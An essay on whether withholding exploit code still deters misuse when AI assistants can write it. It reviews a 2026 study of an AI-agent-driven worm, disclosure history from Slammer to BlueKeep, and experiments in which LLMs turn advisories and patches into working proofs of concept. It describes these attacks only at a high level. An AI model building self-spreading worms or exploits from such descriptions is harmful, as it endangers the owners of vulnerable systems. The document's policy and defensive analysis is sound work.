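# Does withholding working code still deter misuse once AI assistants can finish it?

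## What is held back, and why it is meant to deter misuse

Researchers who discover something that people could use for harm often publish the discovery but withhold the part that would make it usable. For example, a security researcher might describe a flaw in a program without posting the code that exploits it, and a biologist might report an experiment but leave out a sequence or part of the method. Anyone who wants to copy the result must then supply the missing part, and researchers hope that the skill, time and money this takes will stop most people who would misuse it, or at least slow them down. The practice developed when people had to write missing code themselves or find someone who could. AI systems can now write code too, so it is no longer obvious how much protection withholding it gives.

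A dual-use release is a publication, tool or dataset that can be used for both protection and harm. Withholding means publishing a result without the working code or steps a reader would need to reproduce it. Friction is the time, money and skill a would-be misuser needs to make up for what is missing.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) shows how withholding works in practice. It describes a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, which a team led from the University of Toronto built and tested. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they relied on stopped them. This one uses an AI model to work out an attack for each machine it meets. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it without its developer's supervision. In 15 runs of seven days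 each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm gained administrator-level control of about 23 machines on average and copied itself to about 20.

Those figures come from machines that were easy to attack, because the team had planted at least one weakness in each and installed no defensive software. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, said there is usually a meaningful gap between what people can build in a laboratory and what causes serious damage outside it. He also expected AI to keep improving.

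The team published its result but withheld the worm's source code, the AI agent's configuration, the experimental data, the name of the model, and some details of the method and of the tools the agent could use. It plans to release the test environment openly, and it is working with the university on a process through which vetted researchers could request the implementation. The paper is therefore a redacted publication, meaning one that appears with methods, sequences or data removed, sometimes with the full version available to vetted readers. The team also chose not to build some features at all. It gave the worm no means of hiding, because demonstrating the threat did not require any. Leaving a feature unbuilt is a stronger safeguard than redacting it, because nobody can steal or leak a feature that does not exist.

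On the paper's question-and-answer page, Guan and colleagues argue that keeping the findings secret would have been unethical, partly because similar research is probably under way elsewhere, including among criminal and state hackers. But if hostile groups are already building such worms, it is not clear whom the redactions would stop. Probably few groups could build one unaided, and the redactions matter for the larger number who could follow instructions but could not write them.

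Coordinated disclosure, an established procedure for handling dangerous findings in computer security, did not fit the worm. Under this procedure, a researcher tells the software's maker first and the public later, often after an agreed embargo. The rival tradition, full disclosure, favours publishing at once to force the maker and its customers to act. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that coordinated disclosure assumes a particular flaw with a particular owner. A hacking agent pursues a general goal against whatever it finds, so its builders have no single company to warn and no patch to wait for. The researchers who built the worm informed several Canadian government bodies before publishing. Beyond that, they had to rely on controlling what readers could learn and who could obtain the code.

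### The levels of release

Researchers can stop at several points between saying nothing and releasing a finished tool. The usual ones for a software flaw are listed below, from least to most useful to an attacker.

| Level of release | What the public has | What an attacker must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | Word that a flaw exists, perhaps with the name of the product | Nearly everything, starting with where to look |
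| Advisory | A public notice that a piece of software has a security flaw, usually with a short description | The exact flaw, a way to trigger it, and the code |
| Published fix | The corrected software, alongside the old version | An understanding of what the change repaired, and the code |
| Method description or pseudocode | An account of the steps, in prose or in outline code that does not run | Running code, and whatever details the account skips |
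| Crash proof of concept | Code that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program, without giving an attacker control | The step from a crash to control |
| Working exploit | Code that uses the flaw to do what an attacker wants, such as running commands or reading files | A suitable target, and sometimes adaptation to it |
| Packaged tool | Software that works for someone who does not understand the flaw | A target |

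Real releases are less orderly than this. A company may ship a fix before it publishes an advisory, and a researcher may post a proof of concept (PoC) that crashes a program, with no explanation. Many sources use "PoC" both for code that only causes a crash and for a working exploit, so a researcher who says she released "only a PoC" could mean either. The difference matters because turning a crash into a working exploit can be most of the work.

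An advisory usually carries a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. A publicly known flaw remains useful to attackers as long as some devices lack the fix, and during that period security people call it an N-day. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Much of the argument about withholding exploit code concerns N-days, because attackers can already learn that the flaw exists and lack only the means of using it.

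In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list the outputs of AI research, from basic insights through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools, and observe that each helps different people. A scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that had almost reached it themselves, while code mainly helps the less skilled, since a capable group could rebuild it from the paper.

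In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) make a related distinction between data hazards and product hazards. A "data hazard" is detailed information or output that creates a risk if it spreads, and it mainly helps adversaries who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers. A "product hazard" is software that someone can use directly for harm, and it also helps people with almost no technical ability or only a weak motive. Withholding the items in the last rows of the table keeps a release from becoming a product hazard. Until recently, turning the released information into a product required an engineer. A coding agent, an AI model that writes, runs and corrects code in a loop with little human help, could plausibly do that work now.

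### The four premises

The case for leaving code out rests on four premises:

1. The missing part is costly to supply.
2. Those who would do harm cannot meet that cost.
3. They cannot get the part elsewhere.
4. The protection outweighs what honest users lose.

The argument for withholding code requires that the code be hard to write, that attackers have no other way to get it, and that defenders not need it more. Withholding code that takes an expert a month to write may still protect nobody, because a criminal forum sells a copy or because the only people interested in the target employ experts. Withholding code may also deter many attackers and still be the wrong choice, if defenders needed it more.

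Shevlane and Dafoe supply most of the theory behind withholding code. They argue that a publication helps attackers only to the extent that they can absorb and apply it and would not have had the knowledge anyway. The people who meet both conditions are in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use what a paper contains but not to discover it independently. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. Ready-made exploit code extends it to less skilled people, because some flaws take very little skill to exploit once the code exists. Withholding the code is an attempt to raise the skill required again.

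An AI assistant that can supply the missing code on request lowers the skill needed to apply a paper, even when the researcher has withheld that code. More people can then apply the same paper. This is the main reason to doubt that withholding code still works as it used to, and it affects some of the premises behind withholding more than others.

The claim that the missing part is hard to produce is the one most directly challenged, and the worm experiment offers some evidence against it. According to Guan and colleagues, the worm exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended, by reading published advisory information while it ran. In the table's terms, it went from advisory to working exploit without a person writing code. Two details limit this evidence. The team had given the worm a reference library of documented flaws and techniques, so the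 model had more than the advisories to work from. Also, only 44% of individual exploitation attempts across all targets succeeded, mostly because of malformed code rather than a flawed strategy, although the worm made up for failures by trying again.

The same paper also offers some support for withholding. The team concludes that the software surrounding the model did more to determine success than the model's raw ability. Earlier evaluations had judged small open-weight models too weak for such attacks, but the team thinks those evaluations used surrounding software that was too simple. The team's own surrounding software is a large part of what it held back. So the experiment suggests that anyone with a good enough agent can now easily produce exploit code for a known flaw, but that building the agent still takes skilled people real effort. The experiment did not test whether a coding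 agent could also rebuild that agent from the redacted description.

The second premise, about people, was always weakest for well-funded attackers, since an obstacle that deters a bored teenager may be trivial for an intelligence service. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering the whole population of wrongdoers, not just the most capable, because many have far less access to talent and computing power than a state does. AI assistants matter here because they change what this less capable majority can do. Happe and colleagues write that the skill needed to build or operate offensive tools has dropped sharply, and that people without training can now have a model write complex exploits for them, skipping the years of study in which a professional would also have learned the ethics of the trade. How far this holds in practice depends on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with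 an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model's strong performance on its own, in a test its developers designed, does not establish how much a novice gains from it.

Attackers could get a withheld part elsewhere even before AI assistants existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, and at first kept back the larger trained versions out of concern that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious group could do the same. It took only one competent outside team to end the withholding for everybody. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" for the general pattern that once a capability has become easy to use, nobody can generally make it hard again. Coding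 assistants increase the number of people who can make a withheld capability easy to use.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the conclusion, which researchers sometimes draw from such cases, that withholding is pointless because someone else will publish soon. If every group reasons that way, every group publishes, and the prediction comes true because they acted on it. Shevlane and Dafoe propose that a researcher ask which decision she would want the whole field to adopt. This is a good answer when the other potential publishers are colleagues who share the norm, but it has less force when the alternative source is a commercial model that will write the code for any customer who asks persuasively, or a downloadable model that no one supervises.

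Honest users lose something whenever code stays private, since defenders use exploits to test their own systems and other scientists need code to check results. AI assistants reduce this loss as well as the protection, because a defender can have the missing part rebuilt just as an attacker can. The balance between protection and loss could therefore shift either way, depending on whether attackers or honest users have better access to capable models and which group is in more of a hurry.

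### Delay and cost

Friction protects people in two ways, and AI affects them differently.

The simpler case is a flaw for which a fix exists or is on its way. Withholding then needs to hold attackers off only until users have the fix. Let W be the time an attacker needs to supply the missing code, and D the time until a user is protected, both counted from the day of publication. The period during which the attacker can strike that user is

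exposure = max(0, D − W).

If the researcher publishes a working exploit on the first day, W is zero and the user is exposed for the whole of D. Withholding the code therefore shortens that exposure by D − max(0, D − W), which equals the smaller of D and W.

Suppose a user will install the fix after 30 days (D) and an attacker needs 45 days to write the exploit (W). Withholding the code then protects the user for the full 30 days. If a better tool cuts the attacker's time to 31 days, the user is still never exposed. If it cuts the time to 20 days, the user is exposed for 10 days. If it cuts the time to one day, the user is exposed for 29 days, and withholding has given only one day of protection. A fall in W does no harm while W stays above D, but each day it falls below D adds a day of exposure. So even if a report shows that AI has made exploit writing ten times faster, it is impossible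 to work out how much protection has been lost without knowing how quickly users patch.

The formula simplifies the real situation. D differs from user to user. It is much lower for a phone that updates itself overnight than for a hospital machine that nobody dares restart, and it has no upper limit for a device that never receives the fix. W differs between attackers, and the value that matters for a given user is that of the fastest attacker who would bother with that target. Once one attacker has written the exploit and shared it, the others need only the time it takes to get a copy. Defenders can also use AI to find, test and install fixes faster, which lowers D. Researchers have measured W for human exploit writers and, more recently, for AI systems, and whether withholding still gives defenders useful time depends largely on how the two compare.

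Where no fix is coming, D is effectively infinite, and delay only postpones exposure. Withholding can then help only by making the attack too difficult for some people ever to attempt. Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from physical security. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and wrote that there was no simple or completely effective countermeasure except replacing the whole system with one that has no master key. Some biological threats also lack a fix. For some viruses, including HIV, every attempt at a vaccine has failed. Software flaws are easier to fix, because a patch often takes only weeks to write, resolves the flaw fully, and, unlike a new lock, can be sent over the internet.

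The extra work needed to misuse a technique has deterred misuse at least some of the time. Ovadya and Whittlestone cite Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video. Researchers had described it three years earlier, but by 2019 nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which made harmful use far less likely. They attribute this partly to competition for engineers, since people able to build such a product had better-paid work. Coding agents relieve that shortage. Withholding code also lacks the safe margin that a fast patch provides. Each reduction in the effort needed to supply the missing part lets a few more people finish it, beginning with those who could nearly manage without help.

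The worm paper involves both kinds of friction. Software updates can remove some of the weaknesses the worm exploited. Others are human errors, such as weak passwords and careless configuration, which no update can repair, as the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* explains. No single patch stops the worm as a method. Its authors hope to give others time to develop detection, divide networks into sections that limit spread, and automate patching. Their prototype took about five days to reach half the test network, slower than older worms, and they expect that time to shrink as models and hardware improve. In the formula's terms, they are trying to keep W high while nobody yet knows D.

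### How often researchers withhold

For all this, withholding on stated security grounds turns out to be a minority practice in the field where one might most expect it. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, examined how academic papers on autonomous hacking agents handle the ethics of their own work. The 2026 revision of the study covers 54 papers:

| What the papers did | Share of the 54 | Number of papers, from the rounded share |
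|---|---|---|
| Released the code | 39% | 21 |
| Printed offensive prompts without the full code | 11% | 6 |
| Withheld the code or restricted access, for stated security reasons | 7% | 4 |
| Said nothing about release | 43% | 23 |

The papers that printed prompts are more open than they may appear. A hacking agent consists largely of a general-purpose model, some connecting software, and written instructions for the model. Publishing the instructions gives away a good part of the tool, and coding agents are good at writing connecting software. The papers that don't explain why their code is missing are harder to place. A reader can't tell whether the researchers held it back out of caution, for commercial reasons, or because nobody got round to tidying it up.

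Happe and Cito found no other concrete countermeasure in the papers that withheld code, though four papers is a small group from which to generalise. If the missing code becomes easy to supply, those papers have no other concrete safeguard against misuse of the published method. The worm researchers did considerably more. They redacted details, controlled access, consulted outside parties and declined to build some features. They also report that they had to design new institutional processes for this kind of research. Each team still largely decides for itself what to withhold, and Guan and colleagues call for shared criteria on which technical details to redact.

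Only two of the 54 papers mention that better models in future would raise the potential for abuse of their work. A published agent improves whenever someone connects it to a newer model, and its author cannot control this. Happe and colleagues cite cochise, an experimental hacking agent that was reportedly 16 to 25 times more successful with models from around November 2025 than with their predecessors. They add that authors in this field have often defended publication on the grounds that their prototypes were too weak for real attacks, an argument that recent models have undermined. Withholding code also protects less over time, because the published descriptions are still available and each new model makes it easier to build from them.

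## What missing exploit code bought before AI assistants

The first premise, that the missing part takes a lot of work to supply, can be checked against the record in computer security. For more than twenty years, researchers there have published some flaws with working code and others without it, so we can compare what attackers did in each case. The record is messy, but on balance it suggests that missing code held back less skilled attackers for weeks or months when a flaw was hard to exploit, and that it barely slowed skilled ones.

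### The full-disclosure dispute

In October 2001 Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed security researchers for a run of damaging computer worms. Five worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) had spread within a year, and in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* he pointed out that each used a flaw for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions. Some contained the published exploit code and file names unchanged.

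Defenders of this kind of publication said it helped administrators protect their networks and pushed them to act. Culp answered that an administrator needs only the fix, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing what causes headaches. Few administrators had installed the fixes, although software makers had released some as much as a year before the worms. He wanted researchers to announce what a flaw affected and how to remove it, but not how to exploit it. He did not expect this to end worms, but he wanted to "raise the bar" because published instructions let relative novices build destructive ones.

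Bruce Schneier, founder of the security company Counterpane, replied in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* the following month. He wrote that when researchers reported flaws quietly to CERT, a clearing house founded in 1988, it published details only once a fix existed, so software makers had no reason to hurry and many flaws stayed open for years. In his experience, a description without code did not make them act either, because they could dismiss the flaw as theoretical. He also argued that demonstration code is the only way to check that a fix works.

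Schneier still agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal, because a finished tool lets people without the skill carry out attacks. He wanted researchers to be free to publish demonstration code but not tools for novices, and he admitted that the two were hard to distinguish.

So the two men disagreed mainly about demonstration code, partly over the factual question of how much work it saves an attacker. Culp's worms don't answer that question, because a worm author who copied published code found copying easier than writing but might still have managed without it.

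### Slammer and Blaster

An early estimate of how much work published exploit code saves an attacker came after Slammer, a worm that spread on 25 January 2003. Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that the British researcher David Litchfield had found. Microsoft had released a fix in July 2002, and Litchfield had shown his exploit code at the Black Hat security conference that August. The worm infected thousands of servers a minute and disrupted essential services in several places, including the 911 emergency system in Washington state.

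Litchfield first told the Washington Post that he would "probably no longer publish such code". *David Litchfield talks about the SQL Worm in the Washington Post* (Smith, 2003) relayed the remark to the Bugtraq security mailing list. Litchfield's reply on the list (2003) the same day was less definite. He had compared the worm with his own code and concluded that its author had used his as a template. But the author clearly knew how to write such exploits, and Litchfield thought his code had saved "around 20 or so minutes".

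He then changed his mind twice in a week. Fisher (2003), in *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions*, reported on 30 January that he was leaning towards deciding case by case, with a grace period before any release. More than 100 people had written to him, all asking him to keep publishing, but they were readers of a mailing list devoted to disclosing flaws and so not a neutral sample. By 5 February he had decided to continue, and Leyden (2003), in *Slammer*, printed his reasons. His main reason was that a skilled person can compare the fixed program with the old one, find the flaw within minutes and write an exploit soon afterwards. Litchfield believed that thousands of people could do this, so withholding his code would not stop them and would leave the makers of defensive products with less to work with.

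The twenty-minute figure is an estimate by Litchfield, whose code the worm had used, and he had some reason to want the number to be small. It is plausible for this flaw, which he later called trivial to exploit, but it doesn't apply to harder ones. The timing also supports him, because the worm appeared about six months after the fix, and an author who had needed an extra month would still have found most servers vulnerable. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, written in 2010, Litchfield guessed from his security tests that nine in ten SQL servers had lacked the fix before the worm and only one in ten lacked it immediately afterwards. If he is roughly right, users were patching so slowly that no realistic delay in writing the exploit would have given most of them time to finish.

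The Blaster worm, also from 2003, appeared despite the opposite policy. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) recalls that Last Stage of Delirium, the group that found the underlying Windows flaw, considered it so serious that it refused to disclose any details, a major break with custom at the time. The post gives a first-hand account of a team that was then writing attack signatures for an intrusion-prevention product. The team needed those details, so it worked them out from Microsoft's fix and wrote its own exploit.

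### BlueKeep

The best evidence for withholding exploit code comes from BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-desktop feature of older versions of Windows. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without a password, which made a self-spreading worm possible. Microsoft considered the flaw serious enough to issue a fix even for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting five years earlier.

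| Date in 2019 | Days after the fix | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 0 | Microsoft released the fix |
| 19–20 May | 5–6 | Researchers at McAfee, Zerodium and Kaspersky had code that crashed a vulnerable machine |
| 21 May | 7 | McAfee announced a working exploit and withheld it |
| 31 May | 17 | A scan found 972,829 vulnerable machines exposed to the internet |
| 23 July | 70 | The same company's scan found 788,214 |
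| 6 September | 115 | The Metasploit project published the first public working exploit |
| 23 October | 162 | Decoy machines began to crash under the first confirmed attacks |

Skilled teams did not need anyone else's code to build an exploit. TechTarget's *BlueKeep Windows Remote Desktop flaw gets PoC exploits* (2019) dates the first crashes to within a week of the fix, and McAfee had full control of a test machine two days after its first crash. McAfee withheld its exploit, explaining in *RDP Stands for “Really DO Patch!”* (2019) that releasing it would not be responsible and might help malicious people. Sophos researchers also built an exploit from the fix, by an "arduous process", and withheld it, according to the company's *BlueKeep PoC demonstrates risk of Remote Desktop exploit*.

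Not everyone withheld working code. That summer the security company Immunity added a BlueKeep exploit to Canvas, a toolkit it sold to subscribers. Immunity's founder, Dave Aitel, defended the decision to Franceschi-Bicchierai in *Cybersecurity Firm Drops Code for the Incredibly Dangerous Windows BlueKeep Vulnerability*. He said that every fix reveals the flaw to exploit writers, and that customers who know other people hold private exploits need one of their own to test their defences.

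Metasploit, a free security-testing toolkit that the company Rapid7 maintains with volunteers, had also received exploit code early in the summer, according to Rapid7's *Initial exploit PR for BlueKeep* (2019). The project tested and extended the code for months before publishing it. Rapid7 wrote in *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) that the project released the code because defenders who depend on free tools need access to the attacks they face, and because it wanted outside help to make the code reliable.

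The events that followed Metasploit's release of its exploit code are the best evidence that the missing code had mattered. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks, explained* (2019) reports that crashes of the affected Windows service began to rise on the day of the release, from about 10 to about 100 a day. In October, decoy machines run by the researcher Kevin Beaumont started crashing, and Microsoft worked with him and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, to trace the crashes to Metasploit's code. The attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software, and Microsoft thought they had probably run a similar campaign in September without BlueKeep.

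A criminal group with working infrastructure and an obvious use for the exploit apparently did not write one during the months when none was public. It then began using a free one within seven weeks. Hutchins, an expert on this kind of attack, had told Franceschi-Bicchierai in the summer that criminals were only weeks from a good exploit of their own. He seems to have overestimated how much effort these attackers would make.

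There are reasons to be cautious about the BlueKeep evidence. The extra crashes in September may have come partly from people testing their own machines. Microsoft warned that attackers could use BlueKeep without leaving obvious traces, so some may have used private exploits earlier without anyone noticing. The flaw was also hard to exploit. Specialists spent months on Metasploit's version, and it still covered only some versions of Windows, needed the user to enter details of the target by hand, and crashed the machine if those details were wrong. Much of the difficulty for attackers therefore came from the flaw itself, and researchers preserved that difficulty by withholding their code. Withholding code would have preserved little if the flaw had been as simple to exploit as Slammer's.

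Users left most exposed machines vulnerable during this time. Dahlberg (2019), in *State of BlueKeep Exposure & Insight Into Affected Systems*, gives the two scan counts in the table above, which the security-ratings company BitSight collected. The number of exposed machines fell by 19% between the end of May and 23 July. It fell by about 5,244 a day until 2 July, but by only about 831 a day over the next three weeks. Each further week of withholding therefore helped less than the one before, at least for machines visible from the internet.

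The feared worm had still not appeared by November, two months after the code became public. At that point, Microsoft knew of no verified BlueKeep attacks involving ransomware or anything else besides the coin miner. Publishing the code helped criminals, but the recorded harm was much smaller than researchers had worried about when they kept their exploits private.

### WannaCry's 59 days

WannaCry, the worm that people feared BlueKeep would repeat, encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017 and demanded payment to release them. It is now a common example of how slow exploit writing used to be. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) describe comparing fixed and unfixed software as slow, specialised work that used to give defenders time. Their first example is WannaCry, which struck 59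 days after the fix was released.

Microsoft's *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019) shows that WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix on 14 March. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of exploits, including EternalBlue, which WannaCry later used. Because working code was public for the last 28 days, WannaCry's creators did not have to reconstruct an exploit from the fix, and the 59 days do not measure how long anyone took to write one.

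WannaCry fits the case for withholding in one respect, since the mass attack came after the code was public and not during the 31 days when attackers had only the fix. But it is a poor example of successful withholding, because the exploit already existed and somebody leaked it, which broke the third premise, that attackers cannot get the missing part elsewhere. Many users had still not installed the fix after almost two months.

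In all three cases the attackers used code that someone else had made public. They took about six months to use it with Slammer, 28 days with WannaCry and 47 days with BlueKeep, so having the code evidently did not lead to an immediate attack. But these cases are famous for the damage or alarm they caused, so they are a poor guide to ordinary flaws.

### Exploits from patches in 2008

A researcher who withholds an exploit usually cannot withhold the fix as well. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) asked whether a computer could produce an exploit from the fix automatically. Many fixes add a check that rejects dangerous input, which reveals roughly where the flaw is and what triggers it. The team's software compared the old and new versions of a program, looked for the added check, and calculated an input that would fail it. It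 then tested whether that input caused trouble in the old version.

The team tried the method on five Microsoft programs and got a result for each, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws. They compared these times with a measurement of Windows Update, in which about 24 hours passed before 80% of the observed computers had checked for a new fix. Someone who received a fix early could therefore, in principle, attack other users before they had a chance to download it. If attackers could work that fast, withholding exploit code would protect users for a few minutes at most.

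The results were narrower than that conclusion suggests. By "exploit" the team meant any input that made a program behave unsafely. In three cases the first output crashed the program, and the team had to try repeatedly to gain control. In a fourth it froze the computer. Only one output, which exposed protected files, was directly useful to an attacker from the start. The method also worked only where the fix added a check. The team tested three versions of it, and none succeeded on all five programs.

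Errata Security made much the same objection within days of reading the paper. It argued that writing a working exploit takes several stages, and that the software automated only one, which was usually the quickest. Later stages could take an expert several days. But Errata also said that for a major new flaw, somebody probably had a working exploit, produced by hand, within 24 hours of the fix, and that it did this itself a couple of times a month.

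That was one practitioner's impression, and McAfee needed seven days for BlueKeep, which suggests that hard flaws took longer. Still, people on both sides of the 2008 argument believed that withholding code gave little protection against experts. They disagreed about whether a machine could replace the expert, which would matter most for people who didn't have one. Today's claims about AI and exploit writing raise the same questions of whether the output is a crash or a working exploit, and how much of the job the machine did.

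### How quickly attackers used known flaws

Studies of many flaws show the usual speed of exploitation better than famous worms do. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) examined 60 flaws for the security company Mandiant, from the start of 2018 to the third quarter of 2019. Attackers exploited most of them before a fix existed. The other 42%, about 25 flaws, were N-days, exploited only after a fix was available.

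Attackers appear to have exploited 16 of the 25 N-days within a month of the fix, although Xiao and colleagues cite this study as showing that 16 "took a month or more to exploit". Metrick and colleagues report that attackers exploited 12% within a week of the fix and another 15% later in the first month. If these are shares of all 60 flaws, they come to 7 and 9, or 16 within a month, which leaves 9 that took longer. They are unlikely to be shares of the 25, because no whole number of flaws out of 25 comes to 15%. The study also describes the time between fix and first attack as very short, often hours or a few days, which supports this reading.

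The correction matters because the figure is a baseline for judging how much difference AI has made. On the corrected reading, attackers had used about 28% of these N-days within a week and 64% within a month, long before coding agents existed. Mandiant later studied 41 N-days from 2023, and the corresponding figures were 29% and 56%, according to CPO Magazine. With samples this small, it is hard to tell whether the rates differ between the two studies.

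Both samples contain only flaws that attackers exploited. If missing code deterred every attacker from exploiting a flaw, that flaw would not be in the data. The studies can therefore show how quickly successful attackers acted, but not how many attacks withholding code prevented. They also rely on the first reported attack, which may come well after the first real one.

Exploit code was often missing only briefly. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 exploits in a public archive to their CVE numbers. Of these, 14% appeared before the fix, 23% within a week after it and 50% within a month after it. The archive includes only published exploits, so these figures don't measure how often researchers withheld one for good.

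### Published code and the flaws attackers choose

Comparing flaws that have public exploit code with flaws that don't seems the most direct way to test the value of withholding code. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, with analysis by the Cyentia Institute, allows this comparison for 59,695 flaws that entered the CVE catalogue from 2017 to 2020. It combines reports of exploit code with attacks that security sensors detected. Its figures, converted to rates per 1,000 flaws, are as follows.

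| | Attacks detected | No attacks detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 13 | 52 | 65 |
| No known public code | 24 | 911 | 935 |
| Total | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

Attackers used 20% of the flaws with public exploit code and under 3% of those without it. This gap is weaker support for withholding code than it seems, because about two-thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public code, and nobody detected an attack on four-fifths of the flaws that did have it. "Exploit code" here also includes both proofs of concept and working exploits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working exploits.

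The bigger problem is that some flaws are more worth attacking than others. An easily exploited flaw in popular software attracts both criminals and researchers who publish exploits. Public code and attacks would then occur together even if no attacker read the code.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 flaws are attractive to attackers. Half of these get public code and a quarter get attacked, independently of each other. Of the other 900 flaws, 15 get public code and 12 get attacked, again independently. In total, 65 flaws have public code, 37 get attacked, and about 13 have both. These totals match Kenna's figures, even though publishing the code made no difference to attackers in this example. The real world is probably not like this, but the table alone is not enough to rule it out.

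Attacks sometimes also prompt researchers to publish code. Detection may add to the apparent link between published code and attacks, because sensors more easily recognise attacks that use code the sensors' makers have seen. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service that estimates how likely attackers are to use each flaw, takes published code into account. That is sensible for forecasting whether or not the code causes attacks, but someone deciding whether to publish needs to know whether it does.

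Kenna Security tried to use timing to get closer to the cause. Its *Volume 6* followed flaws from 2019 through the first half of 2020 and found that attacks spread 47 days earlier, on average, when exploit code came out before the fix than when it came out after. With more data, *Volume 7* put the difference at 98 days. The analysts warned against taking either number too seriously, because the gap grows the longer they watch.

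The analysts considered three explanations for the shift: that early code led to earlier patching, that it led to earlier detection, or that it helped attackers. The data did not support the first two. Organisations took an average of 63 days to patch when the code came first and 53 days when the fix came first, and detection signatures also arrived more slowly when the code came first. The analysts concluded that early code harms defenders. They may well be right, but they left out the possibility that the two groups of flaws were different to begin with. When an exploit appears before a fix, attackers may already have wanted that flaw, or the researcher and the software maker may have fallen out. The comparison is also about when people published code, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of never publishing it.

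Among flaws that attackers used, Kenna found about 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations, when public code existed. The same doubts apply to this finding, but if even part of the difference is real, it fits the BlueKeep record: a first attacker often managed without public code, and publication brought in many more attackers.

Comparing attacks on a single flaw before and after exploit code is published avoids some of these problems, because the flaw's appeal to attackers changes little from day to day. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws, in products such as WinRAR, Drupal and Cisco's firewall software, for which possible attacks began within two days of someone publishing a proof of concept or exploit. They believed that such code probably speeds up attacks on flaws that need no action by the victim, but does not always make attacks faster or more likely.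 For the 2023 flaws, Mandiant found no consistent relationship between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Such an average can hide large effects for some flaws and none for others, and a large effect would be expected for a difficult flaw such as BlueKeep.

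## Rebuilding code from a description

In the cases from before AI assistants, skilled people usually reconstructed a missing exploit by studying the fix. A written description alone gives them less to work with. An advisory may be only two sentences long, and a research paper may explain its method in prose and pseudocode, with no runnable code. But AI models are good at turning written instructions into code, so a researcher who withholds the code now has to consider how much of it someone could rebuild from the description.

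Experiments since 2024 indicate that whether an AI assistant can rebuild working code from a description depends on which facts the description contains and what else is public. A short description can be enough if it names the faulty part of a program and explains the cause. A longer one can be insufficient if the reader also needs a password or a working copy of the target. How well withholding code deters misuse therefore depends partly on what the researcher still publishes.

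### One hundred flaws at three stages of disclosure

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, tested this on 100 known flaws in web applications. They drew flaws of five common types at random from the public catalogue for 2017 to 2024, and kept only those in open-source software that they could reproduce. Reproducing them took more than 600 hours. They then asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, to write code that triggers each flaw.

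The models received more information at each of three stages, roughly matching what the public learns over time. They first saw only the catalogue's written description. The team then added the fix (the lines the developers had changed), and after that the full text of the files the fix touched. Each model answered three times and could not run its code and correct it. The team counted a success only if all three answers worked in a test installation.

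The researchers also ran two rounds beyond these stages. In one, they traced each flaw through the program by hand and gave the models the relevant functions, including the route a site visitor could take to reach the faulty part. In the other, they added step-by-step guidance, worked examples and feedback on failed attempts.

| What the models had | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8% | 8% |
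| Description and fix | 13% | 20% |
| Description, fix and affected files | 21% | 34% |
| Description, fix and relevant functions that people had collected | 38% | 54% |
| The same, with guidance, examples and feedback | 68% | 72% |

Given only the descriptions, both models succeeded on eight flaws, and their counts matched within each of the five types. DeepSeek-R1 did better at every later stage, so the descriptions, not the models, probably limited success at this first stage. Three of the eight descriptions spelled out how to exploit the flaw. The other five made the cause clear, for instance by naming the component and the input at fault, and the software had no further defence. Leaving the code out of such descriptions provides very little protection.

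Missing information also explained most of the failures, even when the models had the fix and the affected files. In 81% of GPT-4o's failures, the material did not show how to get from a public page to the faulty part of the program. In 61%, it lacked some of the facts needed to understand the flaw itself. Many cases had both problems. All of these facts were in the software's public source code, and the work of finding them was a large part of the friction.

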